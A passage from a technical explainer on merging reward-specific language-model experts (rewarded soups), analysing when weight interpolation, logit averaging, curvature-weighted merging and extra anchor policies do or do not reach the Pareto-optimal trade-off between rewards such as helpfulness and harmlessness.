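If each objective covers only its own prompt, the sum maximises both, so the Pareto front is the single point (1.43, 1.43). The average is worse on both objectives. The same happens with expected rewards alone, where the sum keeps both experts' gains and the average loses part of each.

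A KL penalty on both prompts removes the corner, because each objective is then also penalized for the changes that serve the other. With equal preference weights, the average is then optimal. This is the log-linear result, which holds with or without disentanglement. A developer therefore has to decide whether the penalty is part of what users value or only a safeguard during training. If it is only a safeguard, the sum is the better policy here.

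However, real helpfulness rewards usually give higher scores to full answers to harmful prompts too, such as a complete poison recipe. Even an expert trained only on benign prompts may become more likely to answer harmful ones. That would violate weight disentanglement, because the definition concerns the model's outputs on those prompts, not which prompts it trained on.

### When both rewards score the same response

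The next example replaces the prompts with a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller and one about opening a lock without a key. Each weight is the log-odds of a detailed answer over a cautious one for one of the questions. The helpfulness reward gives 2 points for a detailed answer to either question. The harmlessness reward gives 1 point for caution about the painkiller and 3 points for caution about the lock. With β = 1 again, the experts are at (2, 2) and (−1, −3).

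Both rewards apply to both prompts, so there are no separate regions and the definition does not apply. If we used its equation anyway, with D_1 and D_2 both equal to the full set of prompts, setting one coefficient to zero would show that the other task vector must have no effect, so no pair of useful experts could satisfy the equation.

The error ξ can still be computed. The sum of the task vectors gives a model at (1, −1), which favours a detailed answer about the painkiller and a cautious one about the lock. Its choice differs from each expert's on one of the two prompts, so ξ(1, 1) = 1. Yet this policy is log-linear, so the soup contains the penalised optimum for every μ. For equal preference weights, that optimum is the average, (0.5, −0.5). In the example with separate prompts, the error was 0, but the soup was worse than the sum on each objective's own prompt. A developer therefore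 cannot use the disentanglement error to determine whether a soup is optimal.

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between separate and conflicting tasks with a small experiment on coloured digits. Two models learned to tell odd digits from even ones on differently coloured datasets. When colour predicted the answer in only one dataset, adding the task vectors lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 5.7 points relative to the separate models. When the colours predicted opposite answers in the two datasets, accuracy fell by 16.7 and 33.7 points. Some of that loss comes from the conflict between the tasks rather than from merging, because no model can follow both colour cues.

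Evidence from language models also gives little reason to expect a clean separation. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They identified the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights, then restricted later fine-tuning updates to those directions. Compared with updates restricted to random directions, these updates produced more skill when trained on mathematics problems and more harmfulness when trained on unsafe examples. When they instead removed the same directions from an update trained on a mixture of both kinds of data, usefulness and harmfulness fell together. Harmful and helpful prompts also activated overlapping regions inside the models.

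These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and searched for subspaces specific to safety. They do not rule out that a particular pair of reward experts could affect separate prompts, but a developer would have to measure that separation before relying on it.

### Adding and averaging

Disentanglement does help with connectivity. Suppose that reward 1 depends only on outputs in D_1. The other experts leave those outputs unchanged, so they all score R_1(θ_0), and the averaged policy scores R_1(θ_0 + λ_1τ_1). Connectivity for reward 1 then becomes

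R_1(θ_0 + λ_1τ_1) ≥ λ_1R_1(θ_1) + (1 − λ_1)R_1(θ_0).

Disentanglement does not guarantee that the inequality holds along the path from the reference policy to each expert, so a developer still has to check those paths, but can ignore the paths between experts.

Weight disentanglement does not support the claim that weight interpolation covers the Pareto front, or that the interpolation coefficients match the reward weights μ. If each expert maximises its own reward and the rewards depend on separate regions of the input space, adding the full task vectors gives a model that is optimal for every μ. The soup scales the task vectors down, so it matches that model only if the smaller vectors still earn the full reward.

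Adding task vectors is safe only if each one leaves the model's outputs on the other tasks' inputs unchanged. Averaging does not need this assumption. With two identical experts, for example, the average is the expert itself, while the sum applies the same change twice. Li and colleagues saw this effect when they applied the first task vector at full strength, as the best coefficient for the second was 1.4 when the tasks were unrelated but only 0.2 when colour meant the same thing in both datasets. Likewise, adding eight ordinary CLIP task vectors at full strength left the model at 32.0%, below the 48.4% it had before fine-tuning.

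Adding task vectors can also give a useful direction when inputs overlap. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that task vectors approximate gradients under standard assumptions. If each expert takes a single gradient step of size η from θ_0, then τ_i = η∇R_i(θ_0), and Σμ_iτ_i is exactly one step of training on the weighted reward. The plain sum of T task vectors points in the same direction as their average but is T times as long.

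In a log-linear policy, moving T times as far from the reference policy is equivalent to dividing the KL penalty by T. If the experts' changes are confined to separate prompts, no response moves further from the reference than it did under one of the experts. But if the changes overlap and agree, their sum can move the policy much further than any expert did, into responses the penalty was meant to prevent.

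## Cases where no interpolated policy is optimal

The log-linear result guarantees that some interpolation of the experts' weights is optimal when the logits are linear in the trained weights, the penalty is a KL divergence and each response is a single token. If any of these conditions fails, every interpolation can be suboptimal for a given user, even when each expert is exactly optimal for its own reward. The known counterexamples are models with only three or four possible responses, so the optimal policy and the best interpolation can be computed by hand.

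### Hidden layers

Shi and colleagues prove in part of their Theorem 2 that coverage can fail for a network with one hidden layer under the usual KL penalty. They call coverage "Hypothesis 1", the name that Rame and colleagues use for connectivity. Their example has one prompt and three responses. Reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the other two, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. Expert i therefore has a logit of 1 on response i and 0 on the others. The optimum for preference weights μ has logits (μ_1, μ_2, μ_3), up to a constant added to all three.

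The network has three hidden units. Its first layer sets the activation of each unit, a ReLU replaces negative activations with zero, and the second layer turns the activations into logits. Expert i uses only hidden unit i. Its first layer gives that unit an activation of 1, and its second layer connects the unit to response i with a weight of 1. All of the expert's other weights are 0.

Averaging the three experts gives unit i an activation of λ_i and a second-layer weight of λ_i, so the logit of response i is their product, λ_i². A user with μ = (½, ½, 0) needs logits of (½, ½, 0), but setting λ = μ gives (¼, ¼, 0).

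No other λ is optimal for this user either. The optimum requires λ_1² and λ_2² to each exceed λ_3² by ½, so λ_1 and λ_2 must each be at least √½, or about 0.71. Their sum would then be at least 1.41, but the coefficients of a soup sum to one. Shi and colleagues use μ = (0, ⅓, ⅔), and the same argument shows that no λ is optimal for any μ that gives weight to exactly two of the rewards.

When the preference weights μ are closer to equal, the soup contains the optimum, but not at λ = μ. For μ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the optimum is at λ ≈ (0.456, 0.456, 0.088). Shi and colleagues warn that even where coverage holds, the mapping from preference weights to merging coefficients can be complicated.

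Interpolation falls modestly short of the optimum in this example. For μ = (½, ½, 0), the optimal policy gives the first two responses a probability of 38.4% each and the third 23.3%. The closest policy in the soup is the midpoint of the first two experts, with 36.0%, 36.0% and 28.0%. The weighted objective is 0.333 for the reference policy, 0.353 for the midpoint and 0.359 for the optimum, so interpolation achieves about three quarters of the possible gain over the reference policy.

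The problem comes from how the experts' weights produce their policies, not from the policies themselves. Suppose all three experts instead use hidden unit 1, with identical first layers, and differ only in their second layers. Their policies are the same as before, but averaging their weights now gives logits of λ_i, and λ = μ is optimal for every μ.

One defence of interpolation is that a shared initialisation favours this second arrangement. For example, a network with all three units active and a second layer of zeros gives the uniform reference policy. The first training step from there changes only the second layer, so the experts keep using the same units, at least initially. Theorem 2 requires each expert's weights to be optimal, but does not require that training could reach them all from one starting point. It therefore shows that coverage can fail, but not how often it does after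 ordinary fine-tuning.

### Adapters and attention

The same squared coefficients appear when developers average low-rank adapters carelessly. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, which are the only weights that training changes. Averaging the products of two experts gives λ_1B_1A_1 + λ_2B_2A_2, the same result as averaging the full weight matrices. Averaging the factors separately gives

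(λ_1B_1 + λ_2B_2)(λ_1A_1 + λ_2A_2) = λ_1²B_1A_1 + λ_2²B_2A_2 + λ_1λ_2(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1).

At the midpoint, each expert's own change is multiplied by ¼ instead of ½. The last term multiplies one expert's B by the other's A, although no training run used these matrices together. In the ReLU example, the corresponding cross-terms are zero because the experts use different hidden units, so only the squared terms remain.

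The average of the products minus the product of the averages is

λ_1λ_2(B_1 − B_2)(A_1 − A_2).

This error is zero if the experts share either factor. Adapter training commonly starts with a random A and B at zero, so experts with the same seed start with the same A. The error appears only as their A matrices diverge. Freezing A removes the error. So does multiplying out each BA before averaging, although the result can have twice the rank of a single adapter. Both methods make the averaged weight matrix correct, but the network's output can still be non-linear in that matrix.

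Attention layers also multiply two trained matrices, a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, to score pairs of tokens, so flipping the signs of both leaves every score unchanged. In 2024, Shi and colleagues trained two T5-large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, and flipped the signs of Q and K in the last two layers of one model. Averaging weights and combining logits gave comparable fronts before the flip, but averaging weights was noticeably worse afterward, even though the flip changed neither model's policy.

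Two experts can have identical attention layers except that the query and key weights have opposite signs. Interpolation then multiplies both Q and K by λ_1 − λ_2, up to a shared sign, so the scores are multiplied by (λ_1 − λ_2)². With λ = (0.7, 0.3), each score falls to 16% of its original value. At the midpoint, all the scores are zero and the layer attends equally to every token.

This experiment confirms that two experts' policies alone do not determine how well their weights average. It is weak evidence against averaging weights in practice, because no ordinary fine-tuning run would flip all those signs at once, and the models merged well without the flips.

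Shi and colleagues also tested coefficients such as (3, −2) and (5, −4), which lie beyond the segment between two 7-billion-parameter experts, one trained for better answers and one for safer answers. For a log-linear policy, the optimum is still θ_0 + Σμ_iτ_i when a preference weight is negative. Combining the experts' logits with these coefficients gave meaningful, increasingly harmful responses, but averaging their weights did not give meaningful text. These networks are therefore far from log-linear at this distance from the segment.

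### A compromise that neither expert shows

Linear logits do not help if the experts contain no information about the best compromise. Wang and colleagues give an example with three responses to one prompt. Reward 1 scores them (1, 0, 0.75), and reward 2 scores them (0, 1, 0.75). The third response is nearly as good as the top-scoring response under each reward.

Without a KL penalty, expert 1 always gives the first response and expert 2 always gives the second. With equal preference weights, each of these responses has a blended reward of 0.5 and the third has 0.75, so the optimal policy always gives the third. The same policy is optimal whenever neither preference weight exceeds 0.75.

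Both experts give the third response a probability of zero, and so does any geometric mean of the two. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining logits can't produce a behaviour that is missing from both experts. In a small experiment on this problem, the rewarded soup also failed to find the compromise, but their method, which trains on many preference weights at once, found it.

This conclusion depends on the absence of a KL penalty. With one, even a rare response's probability carries information about its reward, and averaging the experts' logits gives the optimum. The table shows the result for the same three responses, with a uniform reference policy and equal preference weights.

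| β | Expert 1: first response | Expert 1: second response | Expert 1: third response | Averaged logits (optimal): third response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 17.1% | 36.3% | 39.1% |
| 0.25 | 72.1% | 1.3% | 26.5% | 57.6% |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.0000002% | 0.67% | 98.7% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% | 0% | not available from the experts |

As β falls, both experts give the third response less often, but the optimal policy gives it more often. At β = 0.25, each expert gives it about a quarter of the time, and averaging their logits raises its probability to 58%. Averaging favoured safety information in much the same way in the poison-recipe example.

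At β = 0.05, averaging still works in theory, but it depends on probabilities that training is unlikely to get right. The third response has a probability of only 0.67% under each expert. If both experts make that probability ten times too low, averaging gives the third response 88% instead of 98.7%. An error in the probability of the response that the other expert favours can matter much more. The correct value is about two in a billion, so an expert that learns from its own samples would almost never generate that response. If each expert gives it 0.01% instead, and has the right probability for the third response, averaging their logits gives the third response only 25%.

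Interpolation still works in the counterexample when the penalty is moderate. When the penalty is weak, two experts can score almost perfectly on their own rewards and still combine badly, because the compromise depends on responses that barely affect either expert's score.

### Other penalties

The KL divergence is an f-divergence. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between π and π_ref is the average of f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π_ref. The usual KL penalty has f(u) = u·log u. The function f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of π and π_ref.

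Replacing the usual penalty with a different f-divergence can make interpolation fail even in a network with no hidden layer. Under a technical condition on f, another part of Theorem 2 covers a network whose weights are the logits of three responses. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, the penalty is the forward KL divergence, and, for i = 1, 2, reward i is again 1 for response i and 0 otherwise. With β ≈ 0.16, expert i gives response i a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each.

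For equal preference weights, the optimum treats responses 1 and 2 alike, so the midpoint is the only interpolated policy that could match it. But the midpoint gives the third response a probability of 10.5%, while the optimum gives it 8.6%. Averaging logits produces a geometric mean, which is not the optimum under this penalty. A developer who keeps both experts loaded can still compute the optimum from their probabilities.

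Some penalties cause a deeper problem because no method of combining the experts' policies can work. With total variation or the chi-squared divergence, where f(u) = (u − 1)², an optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. The KL divergence prevents this because the derivative of u·log u goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so reducing a response's probability all the way to zero always raises the penalty by more than it can raise the expected reward. Shi and colleagues call functions with an undefined derivative at zero barrier functions. Both directions of the KL divergence have this property, as does the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

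In Theorem 3, Shi and colleagues consider any rule that computes a merged policy from the reference policy, the experts' policies and the preference weights. They show that if f is not a barrier function and there are at least four responses, then for any number C there are rewards for which each expert is optimal for its own reward but the merged policy's weighted reward is at least C below another policy's. The merged policy can fall short by the same amount on the penalised objective.

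Their motivating example has four responses:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Equal-weight reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| y_2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y_3 | ½ or 0 | same as reward 1 | ½ or 0 |
| y_4 | 0 or ½ | same as reward 1 | 0 or ½ |

One of the two compromises, y_3 and y_4, has value ½ under both rewards, and the other has value 0. Without a penalty, expert 1 always gives y_1 and expert 2 always gives y_2 in both cases. A merging rule therefore receives the same policies and must return the same result, but the optimum is y_3 in one case and y_4 in the other.

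Adding a penalty does not necessarily help. With a uniform reference policy and a chi-squared penalty of strength β = 0.05, the experts and the optimum are unchanged, because the penalty is too weak to spread out their probabilities. The optimum has a penalised objective of 0.35, but no merging rule can guarantee more than 0.20, which it achieves by splitting its probability equally between y_3 and y_4. With a KL penalty of the same strength, each expert would give the good compromise a probability of about 0.00005 and the bad one about 0.000000002, and this difference is enough to identify the good one.

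To prove the result for penalised objectives, Shi and colleagues assume that the merged policy always gives the same response, but the result holds without this assumption. Without a barrier, the penalty in their construction is bounded, so making the rewards large enough produces a shortfall that no difference in penalties can offset.

Theorem 3 covers merging rules such as λ = μ, which do not use the rewards after training. A developer who tries many values of λ on validation prompts does use the rewards at that stage, and so has information that these rules lack. However, the developer can still choose only among interpolated policies.

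Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) reproduce the theorem in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* when discussing why existing methods fall short of Pareto optimality. They argue that rewarded soups and several related methods each rely on a single combined reward and therefore miss parts of the front. They instead maximise one objective while keeping the others above chosen minimum levels.

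This argument does not apply to soups trained with a KL penalty, because Theorem 3 excludes barrier functions. Agnihotri and colleagues use a KL penalty, and by their derivation, the solution to the constrained problem is the optimum for a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights determined by the constraints. When all policies are available, weighted-reward training can reach every part of the front that constrained training can, though constrained training may be easier for a user who can state a minimum level of safety but not a preference weight. In their test on problems with known fronts, Agnihotri and colleagues compared constrained optimisation with DPO runs on four datasets, and none of those runs was a soup.

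### Responses of several tokens

A language model chooses its response one token at a time and normalises the probabilities at every step. Because of this, the optimal policy can lie outside the set of interpolated policies, even when the logits are linear, the objective includes a KL penalty and each expert is optimal for its own reward.

Suppose the first token is a or b. If it is b, the response ends, and if it is a, the second token is c or d. For example, a could start a long answer that continues with either instructions or warnings, and b could be a short neutral reply. The reference policy gives both options 50% at each step, so its probabilities for the responses ac, ad and b are 25%, 25% and 50%. Reward 1 gives these responses 4, 0 and 2 points, and reward 2 gives them 0, 4 and 2. Let β = 1.

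With equal preference weights, every response has a blended reward of 2. Moving away from the reference policy gains no reward, so the optimal policy is the reference policy, which starts with *a* 50% of the time.

Both experts start with a much more often than b. After a, expert 1 nearly always chooses c and expert 2 nearly always chooses d, so each usually produces a sequence (ac or ad) that scores 4 on its own reward. The model has two weights, the log-odds of a over b and the log-odds of c over d. Expert 1's weights are (1.325, 4) and expert 2's are (1.325, −4). Their average has a first weight of 1.325 for every λ, so every interpolated policy starts with a 79% of the time.

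| Policy | ac | ad | b | Weighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 77.6% | 1.4% | 21.0% | 1.34 |
| Expert 2 | 1.4% | 77.6% | 21.0% | 1.34 |
| Midpoint of the soup | 39.5% | 39.5% | 21.0% | 1.82 |
| Optimum for equal weights | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 2.00 |

The midpoint is much better than the average of the experts on each reward, as connectivity requires, but the optimum scores 2.00 on both objectives compared with 1.82 for the midpoint. The soup is also suboptimal for other preference weights. For μ = (0.7, 0.3), for example, the optimum starts with *a* 57% of the time. That frequency reaches 79% only when all the weight is on one reward.

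The cause is the value that each expert assigns to a partial response. Under a KL penalty, the soft value of a partial response s is

V_i(s) = β·log E[exp(r_i/β)],

where the expectation runs over the reference policy's ways of completing s. The optimal log-odds between two next tokens are the reference log-odds plus the difference in their soft values, divided by β. After a, both experts have a soft value of log(½e⁴ + ½e⁰) = 3.325, compared with 2 after b. This gives the log-odds of 1.325. For the blended reward, both soft values are 2.

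The soft value V_i is a convex function of the reward, so the average of the experts' soft values is at least the soft value of the average reward, and usually higher. Averaging logits therefore tends to favour tokens after which the experts would produce different endings. The soft value of a is high for each expert only because that expert can go on to produce the ending its own reward scores highest, but a single policy can't do this for both rewards.

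The size of the error depends only on the experts' policies:

V_μ(s) = Σμ_iV_i(s) − C(s), with C(s) = −β·log Σ_y Π_i π_i(y|s)^μ_i.

Here V_μ is the soft value for the blended reward and y runs over the possible completions of s. The correction C(s) is zero if the experts have the same distribution over completions, and it grows as their distributions diverge. After a, it is 1.325, which is the amount by which averaging overstates the log-odds. After b, the experts' distributions cannot differ, so the correction is zero. If the correction were the same after both tokens, it would cancel and averaging would be correct.

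*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives a step-by-step version of this formula for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which plays a role similar to that of the KL penalty. The correction at each step depends on how much the experts' next actions overlap and on the correction at the following step. Disagreement between the experts late in a response can therefore affect the choice of the first token.

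A stronger penalty again reduces the error. In the two-token example, the soup chooses token a first in 96% of samples when β = 0.5, 79% when β = 1 and 53% when β = 4, while the optimum stays at 50%. The error also matters only where the experts' later disagreement depends on the next token. Two experts that differ in tone throughout a response may therefore cause less error than two that agree after a refusal but diverge after an offer to help.

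The problem affects combined logits as well as averaged weights. The geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for whole responses is still optimal, and gives ac, ad and b 25%, 25% and 50%. But normalising the geometric mean separately at each token gives 39.5%, 39.5% and 21.0%, the same as the soup. Shi and colleagues prove a guarantee for choosing the single best whole response, then use greedy token-by-token decoding as an efficient approximation, which they acknowledge may reduce performance. Here, the best whole response is b, but greedy decoding starts with a and ends with a response that has the same blended reward as b but half its reference probability.

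Combined token logits are therefore an imperfect substitute for the optimal policy when testing an interpolated one. Shi and colleagues ran experiments with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Averaging model weights achieved a higher weighted reward than combining logits at three of the ten mixed preference weightings. With preference weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, averaging model weights scored 0.70 and combining logits scored 0.61. These scores leave out the KL penalty, so they do not show which policy was closer to the penalised optimum.

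## Merging with curvature weights or extra trained policies

When the Pareto set is a curve, no single λ applied to all the weights puts the soup on it. A developer can give different weights different coefficients, which moves the soup off the line segment between the experts, or train more policies along the curve and interpolate between neighbouring ones.

### Curvature as a merging weight

For quadratic rewards, the weighted optimum (Σμ_iH_i)⁻¹Σμ_iH_iθ_i is an average in which each expert counts for more in directions where its reward curves more sharply. Hessian-weighted merging evaluates this formula with estimates of the curvatures H_i. Fisher-weighted merging, which Matena and Raffel proposed in 2022, replaces each H_i with the expert's Fisher information matrix. For large networks, both methods usually keep only the diagonal of each matrix, one number per weight, so each weight gets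 its own ideal coefficient from Lemma 3.

Rame and colleagues suggested combining this method with rewarded soups, but thought the main obstacle was computing Fisher matrices for networks with billions of parameters. A diagonal estimate of the matrix now takes one extra pass through the training data, and some optimisers produce such an estimate during training.

In the example with experts at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and curvatures (4, 1) and (1, 4), diagonal merging finds the exact optimum. For μ = (¾, ¼), it uses coefficients of 0.077 and 0.571 for the two weights. For the pair of matrices with off-diagonal entries of 0.8 and −0.8, diagonal merging only returns the plain average.

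Even perfect curvature estimates can make a merge worse. In the log-linear example with experts at log-odds of 0 and 8, Fisher-weighted merging with equal preference weights gives a policy almost exactly at expert 1, and its weighted objective is 1.3 below that of the plain average. The curvature at an expert is useful only if it stays roughly the same between that expert and the merged policy.

### Approximating more of the loss

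*Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning* (Monzón Maldonado, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) derives several merging methods from a product of probability distributions over weights, one for each task. Each task's distribution is proportional to exp(−ℓ_t(θ)), where ℓ_t is the task's loss, and peaks at that task's expert. Raising these distributions to the powers μ_t and multiplying them gives exp(−Σμ_tℓ_t(θ)), which peaks at the optimum of the weighted loss. The exact distributions are too complicated to compute for a neural network, so the methods multiply approximations instead.

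The merging rule depends on the shape of the approximation. A Gaussian that is equally wide in all directions gives the plain average, while one with inverse covariance H_t gives Hessian-weighted merging. Variational training fits the Gaussian to the loss over a region around the expert, so it can capture more than the curvature at a single point.

The negative logarithm of a mixture of several Gaussians is not quadratic, so the approximate loss can be steep in one place and shallow in another, even along the same direction. Finding the peak of the product then requires iteration. At the current merged weights, the algorithm computes how much each Gaussian contributes to its task's mixture. It then averages all the Gaussians' centres, weighting each by its Hessian and its contribution, and repeats the two steps five to ten times.

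Monzón Maldonado and colleagues present a proof that a more flexible family of approximations never gives a worse merge. They show that a merged distribution is closer to the jointly trained one exactly when its approximate losses have a smaller average error under the jointly trained distribution. They then assume that the more flexible family has the smaller error. But each fit uses only its own task's loss, and the proof does not bound the error between the experts, where the merged models are.

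Their experiments use supervised tasks instead of rewards, and networks from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the best average score each method reached over a grid of task weights. Multitask fine-tuning, in the last column, is the supervised counterpart of weighted-reward training.

| Model and tasks | Plain average | Hessian-weighted | Mixture | Multitask fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits in unequal groups | 76.9% | 80.3% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
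| Logistic regression, digits in balanced groups | 71.3% | 78.5% | 83.2% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-20, groups of CIFAR-10 classes | 63.2% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| ViT-B/32, traffic signs, aerial images, house numbers | 86.0% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 97.3% |
| ViT-B/32, satellite images, cars, scenes | 79.2% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| RoBERTa, three sentiment datasets | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 2B, German and French to English (BLEU) | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 26.7 |

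Logistic regression is the most informative case because the model is small enough to use full curvature matrices. Hessian-weighted merging closed 25% and 37% of the gap to multitask fine-tuning, but it should have closed all of it if unequal curvature were the only problem. The rest of the gap presumably remains because the losses are far from quadratic between experts that were each trained on only some of the digits. The mixtures, with 20 Gaussians per task, closed 76% and 61% of the gap, which is consistent with this explanation.

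In the neural networks, weighting by diagonal Hessian estimates added 0 to 2.3 points. The experts' curvatures may have been similar, or the diagonal estimates may not have captured the differences. Either could also explain Mahdavinia and colleagues' Llama experiments, in which curvature weighting slightly lowered the score.

The mixtures' gains in neural networks may come from averaging multiple training runs rather than from approximating the loss better. For RoBERTa and Gemma, each mixture combined three runs per task with different random seeds, and averaging runs on the same objective often improves a model by reducing variance. The comparison does not include a plain average of the same runs, which would separate the two effects.

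The extra runs also take up most of the compute time. Fine-tuning Gemma took 8 to 9 hours per language pair and 17 hours for both pairs together, while merging took a minute. Three runs for each language pair therefore take about as long as three multitask runs. Using several checkpoints from one run as the Gaussians' centres takes less time.

A developer can also use a merged front as a preview to choose task weights for full training runs. Plain averaging was sufficient for this. Monzón Maldonado and colleagues retrained on up to five of the most promising weightings from the preview, and the best result was within 0.7 points of the best multitask run in every experiment.

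### Searching over coefficients

A different use of quadratics avoids curvature matrices altogether. *MAP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from merged models of the form θ_0 + Σc_iτ_i, where the coefficients c_i need not sum to one. If metric k is quadratic in the network's weights, it is also quadratic in c:

M_k(c) ≈ e_k + b_kᵀc + ½cᵀA_kc.

The matrix A_k has one row and column per expert, not per model weight, so with eight experts the whole expression has 45 unknown numbers. MAP estimates them by building merged models at a sample of coefficients, measuring each metric, and fitting the quadratic to the results. For metrics with a limited range, such as accuracy, it wraps the quadratic in a sigmoid. A standard multi-objective optimiser then finds the Pareto front of the fitted functions without evaluating any more networks.

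MAP needs no gradients and no training beyond that of the experts, only enough evaluations to fit the quadratics. In a test with eight image tasks and 250 evaluated combinations, the goal was to maximise accuracy on one task while every other task kept at least 65% of its expert's accuracy. MAP found a combination that met this constraint, but direct search did not.

Li and colleagues justify the quadratic form by noting that the task vectors are small, with a total magnitude 1–2% that of the pre-trained weights. That is weak support, since fine-tuning changes of this kind nearly double ViT-B/32's average accuracy on these tasks. The regression can still work because it fits the metrics over the whole range of sampled coefficients and does not rely on an expansion around θ_0.

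MAP can find the best trade-offs among merged models but cannot find an optimum outside the span of the task vectors. With eight experts, that span has at most eight dimensions, while the weight space has millions or billions. In the two-weight example with coefficients that sum to one, three evaluations would determine each quadratic exactly. With equal preference weights, MAP would then correctly identify the midpoint as the best merged policy, but it could not reach the better policy off the segment. The paper's ground truth is a grid search over merged models, so agreement with it does not show whether a better policy exists outside the span.

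More recent results on language models suggest that the set of models a merging method can produce often limits the front more than the search method does. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, 2026) merged instruction-following and mathematics versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured each front by its hypervolume, the area between the front and a fixed point with low scores. With a single merging coefficient, guided search was no better than random search on held-out questions for Qwen (0.0659 against 0.0664) and barely better for Llama (0.1036 against 0.1017).

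They then gave each of four blocks of layers its own coefficient, a coarse version of the separate coefficients that curvature weighting provides. With guided search, this increased the hypervolume by 12% for Qwen and 2% for Llama. When they added a third model for coding, the increases were 23% for Qwen and 47% for Llama. These merges used no extra training runs, so variance reduction across seeds cannot explain the gains.

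The results support the view that one coefficient for all weights is too restrictive, but they do not show that curvature determines the right coefficients. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts between task vectors, uses no curvature and did better than block-wise coefficients in three of the four settings. The search required at least 100 rounds of benchmark evaluation for each merge.

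### More trained policies along the curve

Training on a weighted sum of the rewards can produce points on the Pareto set directly. Let θ*(m) be the optimum when reward 2 has preference weight m and reward 1 has 1 − m. A rewarded soup connects θ*(0) and θ*(1) by a straight line. A developer who trains K policies, or anchors, at evenly spaced values of m can connect each anchor to the next, which approximates the curve θ*(m) with K − 1 shorter segments.

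The error shrinks quickly if the rewards are smooth and strongly concave, meaning that their curvature stays above some positive minimum in every direction. Differentiating the stationarity equation (1 − m)∇R_1 + m∇R_2 = 0 with respect to m gives

dθ*/dm = −[(1 − m)∇²R_1 + m∇²R_2]⁻¹(∇R_2 − ∇R_1).

Strong concavity guarantees that the inverse exists, so the curve has no jumps or corners. If the rewards have three continuous derivatives, θ* has two. Let C be the largest value of ‖d²θ*/dm²‖ and let h = 1/(K − 1) be the spacing. By the standard error bound for linear interpolation, a policy interpolated between neighbouring anchors in proportion to m is within

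Ch²/8

of θ*(m). This weight error falls as 1/K².

The loss in the weighted objective falls faster because the gradient of that objective is zero at θ*(m). A small error in the weights therefore has only a second-order effect. If L is the largest second derivative of the weighted objective in any direction, the loss is at most

(L/2)(Ch²/8)² = LC²h⁴/128,

which falls as 1/K⁴. Halving the spacing makes this bound 16 times smaller. Without interpolation, a user would have to take the nearest trained policy, whose weight error falls only as 1/K and whose loss falls as 1/K².

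In the two-weight example, a user with m = ¼ has an optimum at (0.077, 0.571). The best policy in the soup, (0.25, 0.25), is 0.278 worse. If the developer adds the policy trained at m = ½, which is (0.2, 0.8), the best point between expert 1 and this policy is 68% of the way along, at (0.136, 0.544), and the gap falls to 0.013. Going exactly halfway, to match m = ¼, leaves a gap of 0.053. Choosing the best of the three trained policies without interpolating leaves a gap of 0.141. With interpolation, the largest gap over all values of m is 0.45 with two trained policies, 0.013 with three and 0.0007 with five.

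The derivation does not depend on why the Pareto set is curved. Extra anchors help when the curvatures are unequal, and they also help with the token-by-token normalisation that made every interpolated policy start with the same token too often. So if adding anchors improves the results, that is evidence that the Pareto set is curved, but not that unequal curvatures caused the curve.

The argument needs each anchor to be close to its optimum, and all the anchors to be on one smooth curve. Random variation between training runs causes some error that spacing the anchors more closely can't remove. Runs that reach equivalent policies through different hidden units may not be on one curve. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of rewards. Varying the reward weights in steps of ½ takes three runs for two rewards, six for three and 15 for five.

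In a captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues added one anchor, a policy trained on the equally weighted rewards, and it improved the soup's front. They suggest that intermediate policies may help when two experts are too far apart, and that a developer with a larger budget could train several.

A curved Pareto set would produce this result, but it may not be the whole explanation. On the same two rewards, the original soup and a full set of weighted-reward runs had fronts with equal hypervolume. If curvature were the only difference and training were perfect, the weighted-reward runs would have had the larger hypervolume. Rame and colleagues speculate elsewhere that averaging also regularises the network, which may be why soups sometimes beat weighted-reward training. Interpolating between an expert and the added policy could benefit from both effects.

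One proposal for strongly conflicting rewards is to train a policy on all the rewards together, then train each expert from that policy. With quadratic rewards and complete training, this would change nothing, because each expert would reach its own optimum from any starting point. It could help if training stops early or if the KL penalty is measured from the jointly trained policy.

### Starting from mixed rewards

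*Bone Soups*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), keeps one final policy per reward but trains each policy on a mixture of the rewards. The mixture for policy i gives reward i a share b and divides the rest equally among the other rewards. Xie and colleagues choose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If B is the matrix of these shares, with one column per policy, the merging coefficients for a user with preference weights μ are λ = B⁻¹μ.

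With two rewards and b = 0.8, the trained policies are at m = 0.2 and m = 0.8. Users with m between these values get an interpolation, and other users get an extrapolation. At b = 0.6, a user who cares only about reward 1 gets the coefficients 3 and −2. The table shows how the choice of anchors changes the gap in the two-weight example, with the best coefficients for each choice.

| Trained policies at m = | Gap for m = 0 | Gap for m = ¼ | Gap for m = ½ |
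|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (rewarded soup) | 0 | 0.278 | 0.450 |
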